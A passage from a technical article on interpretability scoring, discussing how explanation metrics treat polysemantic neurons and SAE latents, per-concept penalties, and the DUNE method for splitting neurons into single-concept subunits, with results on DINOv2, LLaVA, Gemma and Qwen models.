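where $p_e$ is the judge's prediction with the explanation and $p_0$ is an uninformed guess. The number of concepts in the explanation appears nowhere in this formula. Changing $s$ from correlation to a yes/no test or a ranking doesn't help, and Zhang and Wang accept that their own ranking test has the same limitation. They expect polysemantic features that fire often to benefit most, because the explainer gets more examples and can pick up more of the triggers.

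Where the true concepts are known, researchers can test directly whether a latent has a single meaning. In their experiment with 128 artificial concepts, Zhang and Wang took each latent's highest correlation with any concept and subtracted its second highest. The gap is close to 1 for a latent that matches one concept. If a latent fires equally on two rare concepts, it correlates at about 0.70 with both, so its gap is zero even though the explanation "A or B" would score 1. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation had significantly smaller gaps than the rest. A gap of zero can also mean that a latent matches nothing, so the measure works best alongside an explanation score. It also requires a complete list of concepts, which doesn't exist for real language models.

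For real models, they address this with a 15-word limit on explanations. The limit still allows short lists, and it can penalize a single trigger that takes many words to describe. To check whether the limit had caused the lower scores of dominant latents, they asked for longer explanations on 28 SAEs. Dominant latents still scored lower on average.

### Charging for each part

A more flexible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score for each part of the explanation. The table shows the feature with five equal triggers, each on 1% of tokens, at three penalty sizes. "Nouns" is the vague explanation from earlier, which covers 20% of tokens.

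| Explanation | Score | Charge of 0.10 | Charge of 0.15 | Charge of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Two triggers | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Three triggers | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Four triggers | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Five triggers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| "Nouns" | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

With a penalty of 0.10 per part, the full list of five triggers scores highest, at 0.50. A feature with one trigger would get 0.90, so the penalty distinguishes the two features. At 0.15, naming two triggers is narrowly best. At 0.20, "nouns" beats every accurate explanation, so a penalty meant to expose polysemanticity rewards vagueness instead. Reporting the score and the number of parts separately avoids having to choose a penalty and still shows that the five-trigger feature has a complete explanation.

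Oikarinen and Weng's requirement that each concept add 0.02 to the score acts as a small penalty on length, and it would keep all five triggers here. But it can exclude weak triggers. For the earlier feature with one trigger at strength 10 and four at strength 2, naming the strong trigger gives 0.93, and adding any one of the others gives about 0.95, a gain of just under 0.02. The search would stop at one concept, although adding all four weak triggers would raise the score to 1. For a feature with forty equal triggers, the ten-concept maximum would end the search at 0.41.

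The rule also doesn't always give the best accuracy for the number of concepts it uses. In a version for ResNet-50 that used human labels instead of SigLIP's estimates, it selected 4.37 concepts on average and scored 0.292, while taking the four concepts with the largest weights scored 0.296.

A penalty on the number of parts in an explanation also depends on what counts as one part. For example, "pet" is one concept, but "dog or cat" is two. When the vocabulary came from image labels, the explanation for one ResNet-50 neuron was coral reef, coelenterate (a group that includes jellyfish), digital clock, fish and invertebrate. With the larger vocabulary, it was fluorescent, diving, aquarium, darkness and digital clock. "Fluorescent" and "darkness" suggest that the neuron may respond to things glowing against a dark background. If so, it has one trigger, but the penalty counts five concepts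 in both explanations.

Extra parts can also fit noise. Suppose a researcher tries all 8,438 concepts on the 640 tokens of a typical OpenAI-style test, and none is related to the neuron. Their chance correlations with the unexplained activity would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest would be about 0.15. Adding that concept to an explanation that scores 0.16, the GPT-2 XL average, would raise the score to about 0.22 on those tokens but wouldn't help on new ones. A penalty of 0.02 wouldn't prevent this. Oikarinen and Weng largely avoid the problem by checking each addition on about 5,000 images not used to fit the weights, where chance gains are far smaller than 0.02.

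### Splitting the neuron instead

Researchers can divide a neuron into pieces that each fit one concept, instead of adding concepts to an explanation until it fits the whole neuron. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this without changing the network's output.

A neuron's value before its activation function is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. DUNE collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and records how much each earlier unit contributed to each activation. It then clusters these records and creates one subunit per cluster. Each incoming weight goes to the subunit for the cluster where it contributes most, or is divided among several subunits if it contributes about equally to their clusters. Suppose a neuron computes $5x_1 + 4x_2 + 2x_3$, where $x_1$ is active for dogs, $x_2$ for violins, and $x_3$ for both. DUNE would split it into $5x_1 + x_3$ and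 $4x_2 + x_3$, which add up to the original sum.

Clustering by cause avoids one of PRISM's mistakes. If an earlier unit detects the letters "ib", medical and business texts containing "ib" activate the neuron by the same route and should stay in one cluster. The method could still split a neuron's examples into several clusters when the neuron has only one effect on the output. Texts about John the Ripper and the Gospel of John may well activate the "John" neuron by different routes, although the neuron promotes the same next word in both cases.

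Bağcı and colleagues test the pieces with a measure they call SIM@1. For each unit, they choose the single concept that best predicts its activation on one set of images, then measure the correlation on held-out images, including those that activate the unit weakly. In the image model DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 0.105 and DUNE's subunits averaged 0.341. Splitting neurons at random into the same number of pieces gave only 0.134, so having more units explains little of the gain.

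The best SAE for DINOv2 scored 0.330, and DUNE's lead over it is about the size of the variation between runs. DUNE's clearer advantage is that its subunits reproduce the original activations exactly, while that SAE lost 15% of their variance. The gain in SIM@1 from splitting also depends on the model. In ConvNeXtV2, another image model, splitting raised the score only from 0.182 to 0.185, while the best SAE reached 0.330.

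DUNE gives each subunit one concept, but it made about eight subunits per neuron in the main DINOv2 test, so a full description of a neuron takes about eight concepts, more than most of the weighted sums. The number of subunits depends on the settings. With fewer example activations, DUNE made about four per neuron and scored 0.286, and with a smaller minimum cluster size it made 11.4 and scored 0.362. There is still a trade-off between score and number of parts, but SIM@1 doesn't penalize the extra parts because it treats each as a new unit.

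The average score over subunits can also differ greatly from how well the concepts predict the original neuron. Suppose a neuron has eight uncorrelated subunits. Seven score 0.5 each but together account for only 10% of the neuron's variance, and the eighth accounts for the other 90% and scores 0. The average score is 0.44, but the weighted sum of the subunits' predictions has a correlation of only about 0.16 with the neuron.

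An experiment with LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, gives better evidence that the subunits do separate things. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that most supported a chosen object, such as a cake. At the best setting, 69% of the new captions left out the object, while 56% of the other objects in the original captions remained. When they suppressed whole neurons instead, the best setting removed the chosen object from 55% of captions and kept 41% of the other objects.

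DUNE was also applied to two small language models, using ordinary written explanations and a Llama simulator in place of SIM@1. It made about 26 to 28 subunits per neuron in these models.

| Language model | Neurons | DUNE | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.070 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 13 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, layer 21 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.071 |

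Splitting helped in all three cases, but a correlation of 0.083 accounts for less than 1% of the variance. SAEs also scored low, so the low scores may come partly from the explainer or simulator.

The explanations are more specific than the scores suggest. The explainer described Gemma's neuron 139 as responding to text about software development and troubleshooting, although the neuron also fired on conversational prose. DUNE split the neuron into 24 subunits. The eight with published descriptions include one for the Middle East, one for biology and one for dates in system logs. Another responds to HTML and CSS, and a fifth to font settings in web pages, so DUNE may have divided a single trigger in two.
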